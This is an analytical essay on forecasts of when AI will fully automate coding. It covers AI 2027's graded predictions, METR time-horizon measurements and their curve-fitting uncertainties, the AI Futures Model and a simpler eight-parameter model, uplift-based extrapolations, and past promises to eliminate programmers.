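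The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that AI models try to fix. In the scenario, scores rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) still counts the prediction as nearly right because Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 82% in late September. It also lists the model behind the 74.5% score at 80%, probably because the two figures allow a different number of attempts at each problem.

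AI's uplift to research was also behind schedule. In a comment on Second Thoughts, one of the graders mostly attributes the low score to a revised estimate of the initial uplift, and only partly to slow growth since. Time horizons were on schedule or well behind, depending on the forecast used. They grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times the pace of the AI Futures Project's published curve, which contained an error. Revenue was slightly ahead, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year against a forecast of $18 billion.

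The estimate had risen by August 2026, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70 to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. New data explains part of the rise, but they also dropped some old predictions from the count, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had missed badly. This time the worst miss was public attention to AI, which had barely changed in the survey they used. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, and that a leading American company would secure itself against organised cybercriminals. Neither seems to have happened.

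There is a good argument for leaving out public attention, since it has little to do with how fast AI learns to code. Leaving it out would raise the estimated pace. But people who grade their own scenario can always find a reason to drop a category where it did badly. They did disclose which categories they dropped, so others can at least redo the calculation.

According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress held steady at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. Mid-2027 is about 27 months after the scenario's release, so the milestone would take about 27 × 0.75 = 20 months at full pace. The end of 2028 is 44 months after the release, so the milestone would come after 2028 only if the pace averaged less than about 20 ÷ 44 = 45%.

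This is fairly strong evidence that the AI Futures Project wasn't wildly wrong about the first 16 months. It's weaker evidence about the next 25 months, because progress on benchmarks and revenue could stay on schedule even if some part of an engineer's job proves harder than the scenario assumed. The calculation also gives no dates for the fourth and fifth milestones.

### Forecasts that were too slow

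On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, predicted how long a software task AI could finish by the end of the year. The longest time horizon, meaning the length of task a model completes 50% of the time, was then about five hours. Her median forecast for December was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By February she thought her forecast was much too low because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at around 12 hours, as she explains in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

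Her mistake was mainly in the choice of trend. If a horizon of H₀ hours doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Starting from five hours and looking twelve months ahead, the answer depends heavily on which years supply the doubling time:

| Period used | Doubling time | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | About 7 months | 16 hours |
| Since 2024 | About 4 months | 43 hours |
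| 2025 only | About 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra had started from a rule of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and added a little in case progress had sped up. She now thinks the most recent year would have been a better guide than the previous seven. She revised her guess to more than 100 hours by December. If that is right, the 20% chance she originally gave to "above 40 hours" will score (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64.

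It may be impossible to tell whether a forecast about METR's time horizons came true, because the measurements can be too imprecise. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the tests contained only 19 tasks longer than eight hours. The model made six attempts at each of these, solving 14 at least once and four every time. METR had timed people on just five of the 19 and estimated how long the rest would take them.

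Ten to twelve METR staff answered an informal poll in late 2025, when the record time horizon was 2 hours and 42 minutes. They gave about a 60% chance that METR would still be able to report a comparable figure at the end of 2026. If it could, they put the chance of a horizon above 16 hours at 68% and above 32 hours at 29%, which implies a median of a little over 20 hours. That median was about twice what the seven-month doubling time would give, but within three months Opus 4.6's horizon was more than halfway from the old record to the median.

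The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, projected that if the trend continued, AI agents would complete software projects of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. Mythos Preview reached the first milestone early, in spring 2026, with a time horizon of just over three hours at 80% success. The dates were extrapolations rather than forecasts, but policymakers who planned around them had less time than they thought.

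Cotra had made a similar but larger error before. Her older model of when transformative AI would arrive assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. A retrospective quoted by a reader in the comments on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* puts the actual rate at 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between a 3.7-fold and a 243-fold gain in efficiency. The rest of the model was fairly accurate, but this error alone was enough to make its predicted date wrong.

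### Is capability always early and adoption always late?

These results suggest a tempting correction. If forecasters underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how quickly companies will use it, one could bring every capability date forward and push every adoption date back. But the record has counterexamples to both halves:

| | Sooner or larger than forecast | Later or smaller than forecast |
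|---|---|---|
| Capability | Cotra's time horizons; the expert panel's programming test | *AI 2027*'s 85% on SWE-bench Verified |
| Adoption | Revenue of AI companies; Krishna's 20-30% of code | Amodei's 90% of all code |

Other forecasts also contradict the supposed rule. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of forecasts for 2025 that erred in the same directions as *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, when the actual score was 81%, and underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Cotra, who took part in the survey, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had been "somewhat too bullish" about benchmarks and "much too bearish" about revenue.

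Whether forecasts were too high or too low seems to depend more on the year than on the type of forecast. Benchmark scores fell short of several predictions for 2025, but coding agents improved faster than expected in early 2026, as the AI Futures Project also noticed. Correcting forecasts to fit either year would have made them less accurate for the other.

"Adoption" can also mean either buying coding agents or letting them release software without review. Companies can buy agents within weeks, and the sellers' revenue rises as soon as they do. Unreviewed release requires changes to rules, contracts and habits. Revenue forecasts have been too low, but no dated prediction of unreviewed release at most companies has come due yet, so there is no record for calculating how much to correct such predictions. The share of code written by AI measures something between the two kinds of adoption,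 and some forecasts of it have been too high and others too low.

### Older promises to remove programmers and operators

As early as 1982, the computing consultant James Martin argued in *Application Development Without Programmers* that demand for software was growing too fast for there ever to be enough programmers. Office workers would have to build their own applications, using query languages, report generators and other tools that let them describe a result without programming each step.

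Martin was right about the office workers. Millions of people now build spreadsheets, reports and small databases without thinking of themselves as programmers. Programmers were still needed for software that many people share, because somebody has to connect it to other systems, keep it secure and change it for years after its first author has left. Lower prices also increased demand for software. Employment of programmers grew, and in 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics was still projecting 17% growth in software development between 2023 and 2033, according to Fore.

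In 2001, IBM made a similar promise about operations. Its head of research, Paul Horn, warned that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to manage. He proposed "autonomic computing", named after the part of the nervous system that controls heartbeat and breathing, in which systems would configure, repair, optimise and protect themselves. In the design IBM's researchers developed, administrators set the goals, and software monitors the system, analyses what it finds, plans a response and carries it out.

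Much of this is now routine. Cloud software such as Kubernetes restarts failed programs, and cloud providers automatically add computers when traffic rises. But engineers have to specify in advance what a healthy system looks like and which responses the software may use. They still deal with failures that nobody foresaw, including faults in the automation itself. Because the software now handles the simple failures, the ones left for on-call engineers are harder on average.

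In 2011 Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at Forrester, called for "NoOps", in which cloud platforms would take over so much that developers would never need to speak to an operations specialist. Something close to this has existed since 2014, when Amazon's Lambda service began letting developers run code without ever seeing the computer it runs on. But Amazon's engineers still have to keep the computers running, and the developer still gets called if the code fails. When Adrian Cockcroft described Netflix's approach as NoOps in 2012, John Allspaw of Etsy objected that Netflix's developers were doing operations under another name.

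This history partly supports the slow case. All three times, a tool took over the predictable work, while people kept the unpredictable work and had more software to look after. If coding agents follow the same course, we should expect fewer routine tasks, more software and many people on call.

The comparison may fail because the older tools worked only in situations their designers had anticipated. A report generator couldn't ask what the user meant, and Kubernetes can't read an unfamiliar error message and work out its cause. An AI agent can attempt both, so it can do some of the work that earlier automation left to people, including repairs to the automation. It also keeps improving after a company adopts it. Growing demand for software wouldn't protect jobs in the same way if agents could supply the extra labour.

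These three examples are also a biased sample, because people remember them for having fallen short. Automation did remove nearly all the jobs of lift operators and of the many people who connected telephone calls by hand. However, those jobs had a narrow set of tasks, and neither required anyone to decide what the lift or the exchange should do next. Specifying software and answering for its failures look more like the work that survived in Martin's time, and better models will reduce the need for people there only if companies are also willing to let the models make decisions.

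## Mathematical models that date the automation of coding

The AI Futures Project gets its dates for the Automated Coder from a computer simulation, which anyone can rerun on the group's website with different assumptions. The group has revised the simulation several times in the past year, and the revisions show which assumptions the dates depend on.

### From computing power to a date

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts with forecasts of two inputs at a leading AI company, its computing power and its research staff. It then repeats four steps:

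1. Staff and AI write code and run experiments, which use up computing power. The model combines these into an amount of research.
2. Research makes the company's algorithms more efficient, so the same chips can produce a better AI. Each improvement is harder to find than the one before.
3. The model multiplies computing power by efficiency to get "effective compute", the computing power the company would have needed to build an equally good AI with its old methods. If computing power grows 2.6-fold in a year and efficiency fivefold, effective compute grows 13-fold.
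4. A better AI does more of the coding, which speeds up the first step.

The model does many runs, each with values drawn from the ranges a forecaster considers plausible. A run reaches the Automated Coder when effective compute passes a required level, and the median is the date by which half of the runs have reached it. Some of the values come from data, and the modelers describe the rest as intuitive guesses.

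The required level is especially hard to guess because nobody has built an Automated Coder. Since August 2026, the model has had three ways to set that level.

The original method is to guess the time horizon an Automated Coder would need and extrapolate current time horizons until they reach it. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo guessed three years of skilled human work, at 80% success, while Lifland guessed about 125 years. If time horizons doubled every 5.5 months, that difference alone would put their dates two and a half years apart. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that perhaps no finite time horizon corresponds to the milestone.

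Another way to date the milestone is to use revenue. The paper fits a curve relating the leading AI developer's annual revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI makes by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. The next step is to guess how much revenue the developer would have when the milestone arrives. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers. The paper forecasts that revenue growth will slow from about 10x a year to between 5x and 7x. If the milestone corresponded to ten times today's revenue, it would be 12 months away at 10x a year and 17 months away at 5x.

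The modelers prefer coding uplift because they find it easier to estimate how much an Automated Coder would speed up coding than how much money its owner would earn. The forecaster enters today's uplift and its growth rate, and the model calculates the level at which AI could do all the coding.

### The uplift method worked through

The August update includes a version of the uplift method that can be done by hand. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the method extrapolates uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds. If uplift is u₀ today and uplift minus 1 doubles every d months, it reaches a target U after

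t = d × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u₀ − 1)) months

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were an uplift of 2x, a target of 20x and a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At 5 months each, they take about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

Other starting points give very different dates, even with the same doubling time and target:

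| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis for the figure | Doublings needed | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | Low result from a METR experiment | 8.9 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2x | High result from the same experiment | 6.6 | 33 | Spring 2029 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4x | Anthropic's staff survey in April | 2.7 | 13 | Autumn 2027 |

Whether the milestone comes before or after the end of 2028 depends on the measured starting uplift. The method is most sensitive when uplift is low. An engineer would finish eight hours of work in about 7 hours 40 minutes at 1.04x and 6 hours 40 minutes at 1.2x, and that one-hour difference moves the forecast by a year.

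The target matters much less. The full model's median case sets it at 32x, and using that instead of 20x adds less than four months. The doubling time matters more because it multiplies the number of doublings needed. Starting from 2x, a doubling time of 3.5 months gives November 2027, and one of 8 months gives June 2029.

Little evidence supports either the doubling time or the starting point. In Anthropic's surveys, average reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. This doubling time was adjusted to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

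Staff may well overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always report twice the real benefit, the doubling time is still right, but the true starting point is 2.5x rather than 4x, and the milestone comes five months later.

Better-informed guesses also vary. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated in April that AI was speeding up Anthropic's staff by about 1.55x overall and 1.75x in research engineering. In July, Kwa (2026) calculated an uplift above 2x for Anthropic's researchers from the company's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The calculation assumes the new code is as good and concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with it.

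### A year of revisions

| Published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A new model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Uplift and revenue added |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

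The December 2025 model replaced the one published with *AI 2027*, which forecast a slightly more demanding milestone called the superhuman coder. With Lifland's median values, the old model dates that milestone to January 2027 and the new one to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two years of this five-year difference to a smaller boost from AI before the milestone. The old model did not account for research getting harder as the easy ideas run out, and it contained a bug. The group attributes the other three years to revised estimates, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the computing power that experiments need. It says these changes to the modelling moved its dates more than new evidence did.

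New evidence mattered more in April. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo, so he also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. The AI Futures Project also gave some weight to the fact that researchers at AI companies were standing by their short timelines.

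The August changes were small. Brendan Halstead published his own forecast for the first time, giving a 60% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. His version of the model gave 70% and nearly 90% for the same dates, which he thought was too confident.

### The jump in November

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In the group's model it must also qualify as an Automated Coder, so the forecast implies that coding will be fully automated by then too. With Lifland's settings, the models' dates for full coding automation had moved from 2027 to the end of 2031 before the group returned to 2027 in this forecast.

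The biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by 1.7x, which is close to 2^0.8 = 1.74. METR thought a total speedup of 1.3x to 3x was plausible, which by the same calculation gives 1.2x to 2.4x for AI's part.

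For overall progress to go 1.7x faster, staff have to work much more than 1.7x faster, because they still have to wait for experiments. Greenblatt estimated in April that staff would have to work 4x faster for progress to go 1.75x faster. He also said that a real 4x speedup for staff would cut his median for the Automated Coder from four years away to about 1.3 years. METR's figure therefore implies a staff speedup close to the one he said would shorten his timeline that much.

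The group admits that its model had not predicted this. Even with Kokotajlo's August settings, the group's most aggressive, the model gave less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress by at least 1.7x in November.

A surprise like that could mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. Suppose METR would report such an acceleration half the time if it were real and a tenth of the time if it weren't. Someone who fully trusted the 4% should then believe there is about a 17% chance that the acceleration is real. Lifland and colleagues instead concluded that their model was wrong. That is reasonable for a model built partly on guesses, but they could not confidently identify the mistake.

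They then tried several other methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
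| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming AI can keep accelerating its own software research | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match a 1.7x acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The February date is the weakest. With Kokotajlo's settings, matching a 1.7x acceleration requires discarding at least 96% of the runs, and the remaining runs may be unusual in other ways. The date also gets later if the runs must match an estimated acceleration of 1.2x in May. The other methods are less varied than they look, because much of their data comes from one company. If METR overestimated AI's effect at Anthropic, several of the dates would shift together.

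Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, similarly now thinks that more computing power for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration, although he had earlier written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings. If so, some of the progress that METR credits to AI would have happened without it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks the dates moved in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows development.

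### A model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa built one with eight, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It needs only two equations:

S′ = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

The first equation gives S′, the rate at which software efficiency S improves. L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so dividing L by 1 − f gives the labour available for each of them. The exponent α sets how much adding labour helps, ζ does the same for computing power, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find.

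The second equation converts effective compute, C × S, into the fraction of tasks automated. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. σ is an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1, and v sets how quickly automation rises as effective compute grows.

If the automated tasks take almost no time, uplift is 1 ÷ (1 − f), where f is the share of tasks AI does. Uplift is 2x when AI does half the tasks, 20x at 95% and 100x at 99%. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026.

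If 1/v is 3, effective compute has to grow twentyfold to raise automation from 50% to 73%, and twentyfold again to reach 88%. Getting from 50% to 99% takes about a millionfold increase. At January's growth rate of about 13x a year, that would take 5.4 years. With 1/v at 2, it would take a ten-thousandfold increase and 3.6 years. Kwa considered values from 1.5 to 4.2 plausible, so this one guess can move the date by years. (These sums leave out the extra speed that AI adds to research and the slower growth in computing power that Kwa expects after 2029.)

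The full model's median date for 99% automation is 2032. Uplift would reach 20x, Kokotajlo's threshold for the Automated Coder, at 95% automation, probably a year or two earlier. The comparison is rough because Kwa's tasks cover all AI research, while Kokotajlo's figure covers only coding.

Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and doesn't put much weight on the exact date. He is more confident that any reasonable model will predict a superhuman AI researcher before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. His own model gives a later date only if automation is slow and returns to research worsen rapidly.

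AI never does 100% of the work in Kwa's model, because the S-shaped curve only approaches 1. The equivalent curve for coding in the AI Futures Model levels off at 105% by default, so coding is fully automated at some finite level of capability. Whether the last human task ever disappears is therefore an assumption built into each model, and neither result is evidence that "no human step" is possible.

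### Curves that fit the past and disagree about the future

In 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the *AI 2027* timelines model. One of its main targets was a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05 and the one after that about 3.65. The total for infinitely many doublings is

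4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, however short it was at the start. When someone reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035. In the model, this curve had about 40% of the probability, and the 10% was fixed, with no uncertainty.

Past data can't show which curve is right. titotal fitted two curves to METR's measurements about equally well, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

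The newer model has the same problem when it relies on time horizons. Kwa found that changing the parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling gets could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In December 2025 Kokotajlo reported that replacing his accelerating curve with a plain exponential delayed his date by about five years, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time seen since 2024 brought it back to 2030.

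Kokotajlo defends the accelerating curve by arguing that AI's time horizon will eventually be infinite in effect. Today AI does better than people on short tasks, but people gain more from extra time. Once AI gains as much from each extra hour as people do, no task will be long enough for people to overtake it. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that an AI with a ten-year horizon could be far better than any engineer, so the trend never has to reach infinity. Kokotajlo accepted that a plain exponential with a lower required horizon was also reasonable. His argument is good evidence that the curve eventually bends upwards, but it doesn't show that this will happen before 2028.

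The AI 2027 team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, but maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and challenged critics to build a better model. The team first said that the critique wouldn't move its median much, then conceded that it might. Lifland later said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the timelines forecast mainly set out the team's reasoning and did not determine the scenario's dates, which would have taken a lot of rewriting to change. The flaws in the model therefore don't refute the scenario, but the model gave it less support than many readers probably assumed.

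Naam (2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*) objects to the data instead of the curve. He compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with the length of task that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based figures are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at a doubling time of 4 months. He also finds that OpenAI's internal figure is growing more slowly than the benchmark-based one. These differences are a serious problem for forecasts based on time horizons, but less so for the uplift method, which tries to measure the effect on real work directly.

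Agreement between methods can also be misleading. In August Kokotajlo noticed that methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him "basically the same answer, independently", and he became slightly more confident. But he had supplied the guesses for all three methods, and all three use the same forecast of how fast effective compute will grow. If that forecast is too high, all three dates will be too early. The authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and say they tried not to look at the results while choosing values. But Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift method before he set his uplift values.

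### What the dates leave out

The AI Futures Project's dates don't account for a pause or substantial slowdown, though its authors are calling for one. For example, if there is a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028 with development at full speed, and a 20% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past that date, the overall probability is 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%.

In the model, an Automated Coder has to match a leading AI company's entire human coding staff working without AI, and it can use 5% of the company's computing power. An ordinary bank doesn't have that much computing power, so it would have to either rent a smaller amount of the AI's work or wait until the AI became much cheaper to run.

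Neither model includes release approvals or on-call rotas. The closest milestone is what the AI Futures Project calls a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could do 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation with a large technology company's resources. Those jobs would presumably include most site reliability engineering. In November the project gave such an AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

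This forecast is less well supported than the one for coding. The group describes its conversion from skill at AI research to general ability as very rough. Tadepalli points out that METR's findings about Anthropic are not evidence for that step, because AI may first need data that is slow to collect from fields outside AI research. For cloud operation, that could include records of rare failures in systems that no AI company runs.

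## Benchmark trends: how long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon comes from a set of software tasks that both people and AI agents attempt. The AI Futures Project extrapolates it in one of its methods for forecasting when the Automated Coder will arrive. The trend has been steep since 2019 and has become steeper. Its implications for 2028 depend on how reliable an agent needs to be and how closely the tasks resemble looking after real software.

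### From timed people to a curve

Until this autumn METR used 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. To time the tasks, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, which limits the effect of one very slow person. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

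An agent then attempts each task about six times, and the scoring program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for attempts that fooled the program without doing the work. METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t. Plotted against the logarithm of t, this is an S-shaped logistic curve. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the time horizon at any success rate:

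t = h × ((1 − p) ÷ p)^(1/β)

At 80% success, (1 − p) ÷ p is one quarter, so the 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may solve some of them every time and fail others every time. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the agent solved around a third of the tasks near that length on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task either all passed or all failed, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Running the agent again therefore helps less than one might expect.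 But a company that knows which jobs an agent always gets right could stop supervising those jobs long before the agent is reliable on all jobs of that length.

### How short a reliable task is

Few companies would let an agent release software alone if it failed half the time. METR's curve also gives the length of task an agent can finish 80% of the time. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports METR's time horizons for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the leading model of April 2026, as 17.4 hours at a 50% success rate and 3.1 hours at 80%. METR calculated these figures after its March correction of a mistake that had made its curves too shallow and raised recent models' 50% horizons by up to a quarter.

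Dividing 3.1 by 17.4 gives 0.178. For (1/4)^(1/β) to equal 0.178, β has to be about 0.80, and the other horizons follow from that:

| Success rate | Time horizon of Mythos Preview on this curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 17.4 hours |
| 80% | 3.1 hours |
| 90% | 1.1 hours |
| 95% | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 3.4 minutes |

So a model with a 50% chance of finishing a job that takes a person two working days would be 99% reliable only on jobs that take a person less than four minutes. The same model would have about a 70% chance of fixing Google's average incident, which takes six hours of work, if repairing live systems were like METR's tasks. Benchmarks of incident repair test more directly how well models repair live systems.

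METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them so short that timing people accurately is hard. A few broken tasks or a different fitted curve could also change the estimate a lot.

An analysis of the method that METR published in March shows how large the effect can be. It altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. This happened because removing a few failures on trivial tasks makes the fitted curve of success rate against task length fall more steeply.

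Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to Mythos Preview, its 99% horizon would be about an hour and a half instead of 3.4 minutes. The 99% figure therefore gives only a rough idea of how much shorter tasks must be for AI to finish them reliably. Its growth rate may be easier to guess. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as those at lower reliability, because the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar.

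### A faster trend and a test that ran out

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) measures AI ability by task length because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. In METR's first data, from March 2025, the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old tasks. For models since 2024 alone, the doubling time was 89 days.

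Part of this acceleration came from changing the tasks. On the old set, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes, about 26 times as long. On the new set, the same models had horizons of 3.5 and 214 minutes, a 61-fold difference. METR considers the new set an improvement, and the new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error. Even so, the choice between 131 and 165 days depends partly on which set of tasks one trusts.

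The larger set soon became saturated, meaning that the best models passed so much of it that their scores no longer showed which was better. METR's set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and none longer than 30 hours, so a handful of tasks could decide a model's result. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes on all the tasks, but only 7 hours and 11 minutes without those whose text is public. Five machine-learning tasks accounted for most of the difference. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is just good at that type of problem.

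METR added Mythos Preview to its series on 8 May 2026, at 17.4 hours, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It then stopped extending the series, so the models released over the summer had no comparable figure.

Other coding tests are close to their limits too. In Vibe Code Bench, models build web applications from short descriptions. Malo and colleagues found that nine recent models scored between 86% and 92%. The score is the average share of tests passed, so an application can score well even if its payment button is broken. The benchmark also doesn't test security, connections to other systems or keeping the application running once it is built.

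METR followed up on 20 November with longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

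The older data roughly agree with this. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, about five months after Mythos Preview. The increase from 17.4 to 40 hours is 1.2 doublings, or one every four to five months. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, and "about a working week" is approximate, so the difference from 3.6 months means little.

### Two more years of doubling

If the 50% horizon is 40 hours at the end of 2026, the formula Cotra used for her forecast can project it to the end of 2028, 24 months later. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would be 40 × 2^(24/3.6), or about 4,000 hours, and with a doubling time of seven months it would be about 430 hours. The table adds rough figures for higher reliability, assuming that the curve keeps the slope it had for Mythos Preview.

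| Doubling time | 50% horizon at the end of 2028 | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019–2025) | 430 hours | 77 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 4.3 months (since 2023, older tasks) | 1,900 hours | 340 hours | 6 hours |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 4,000 hours | 720 hours | 13 hours |

A working year is about 2,000 hours, so the fastest of these trends leads to tasks of two years' work and the slowest to tasks of two and a half months' work. Even the slowest trend would cover most individual changes to a program. If 40 hours was already the record in September rather than December, the fastest trend would give a horizon nearly twice as long at the end of 2028.

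These figures support the accelerated case less at higher success rates. In April Kokotajlo guessed that an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year, or about 2,000 working hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months from the table's 720 hours, it will reach that length in about mid-2029. He forecast an earlier date because he expects the doublings to get faster. At 99%, the fastest trend gives a horizon of only 13 hours, though this estimate depends heavily on the choice of curve. An agent that reliable on jobs of that length could handle a large share of routine changes and repairs without help.

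Malo and colleagues published similar extrapolations in October, using data that ended with Mythos Preview. Their faster trend, which doubles about every 129 days, reached a working week at 50% success around December 2026, close to what METR then measured. At 80% success, their two trends reach a working month between September 2028 and August 2030, and a working year between January 2030 and August 2032. They warn that these dates are extrapolations of a benchmark and don't show when agents could reliably build and maintain complete products.

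The time horizon doesn't include the cost of running an agent. That cost might delay adoption by ordinary companies, but the price of a given level of performance has been falling quickly. On a coding benchmark called Aider, the cheapest run that solved at least 60% of the problems cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 by August 2025.

### Will the line stay straight?

A constant doubling time is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but other curves might fit as well or better. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to earlier results and checked how well each predicted later ones, mainly over the next six months. It did this for the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks and a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML.

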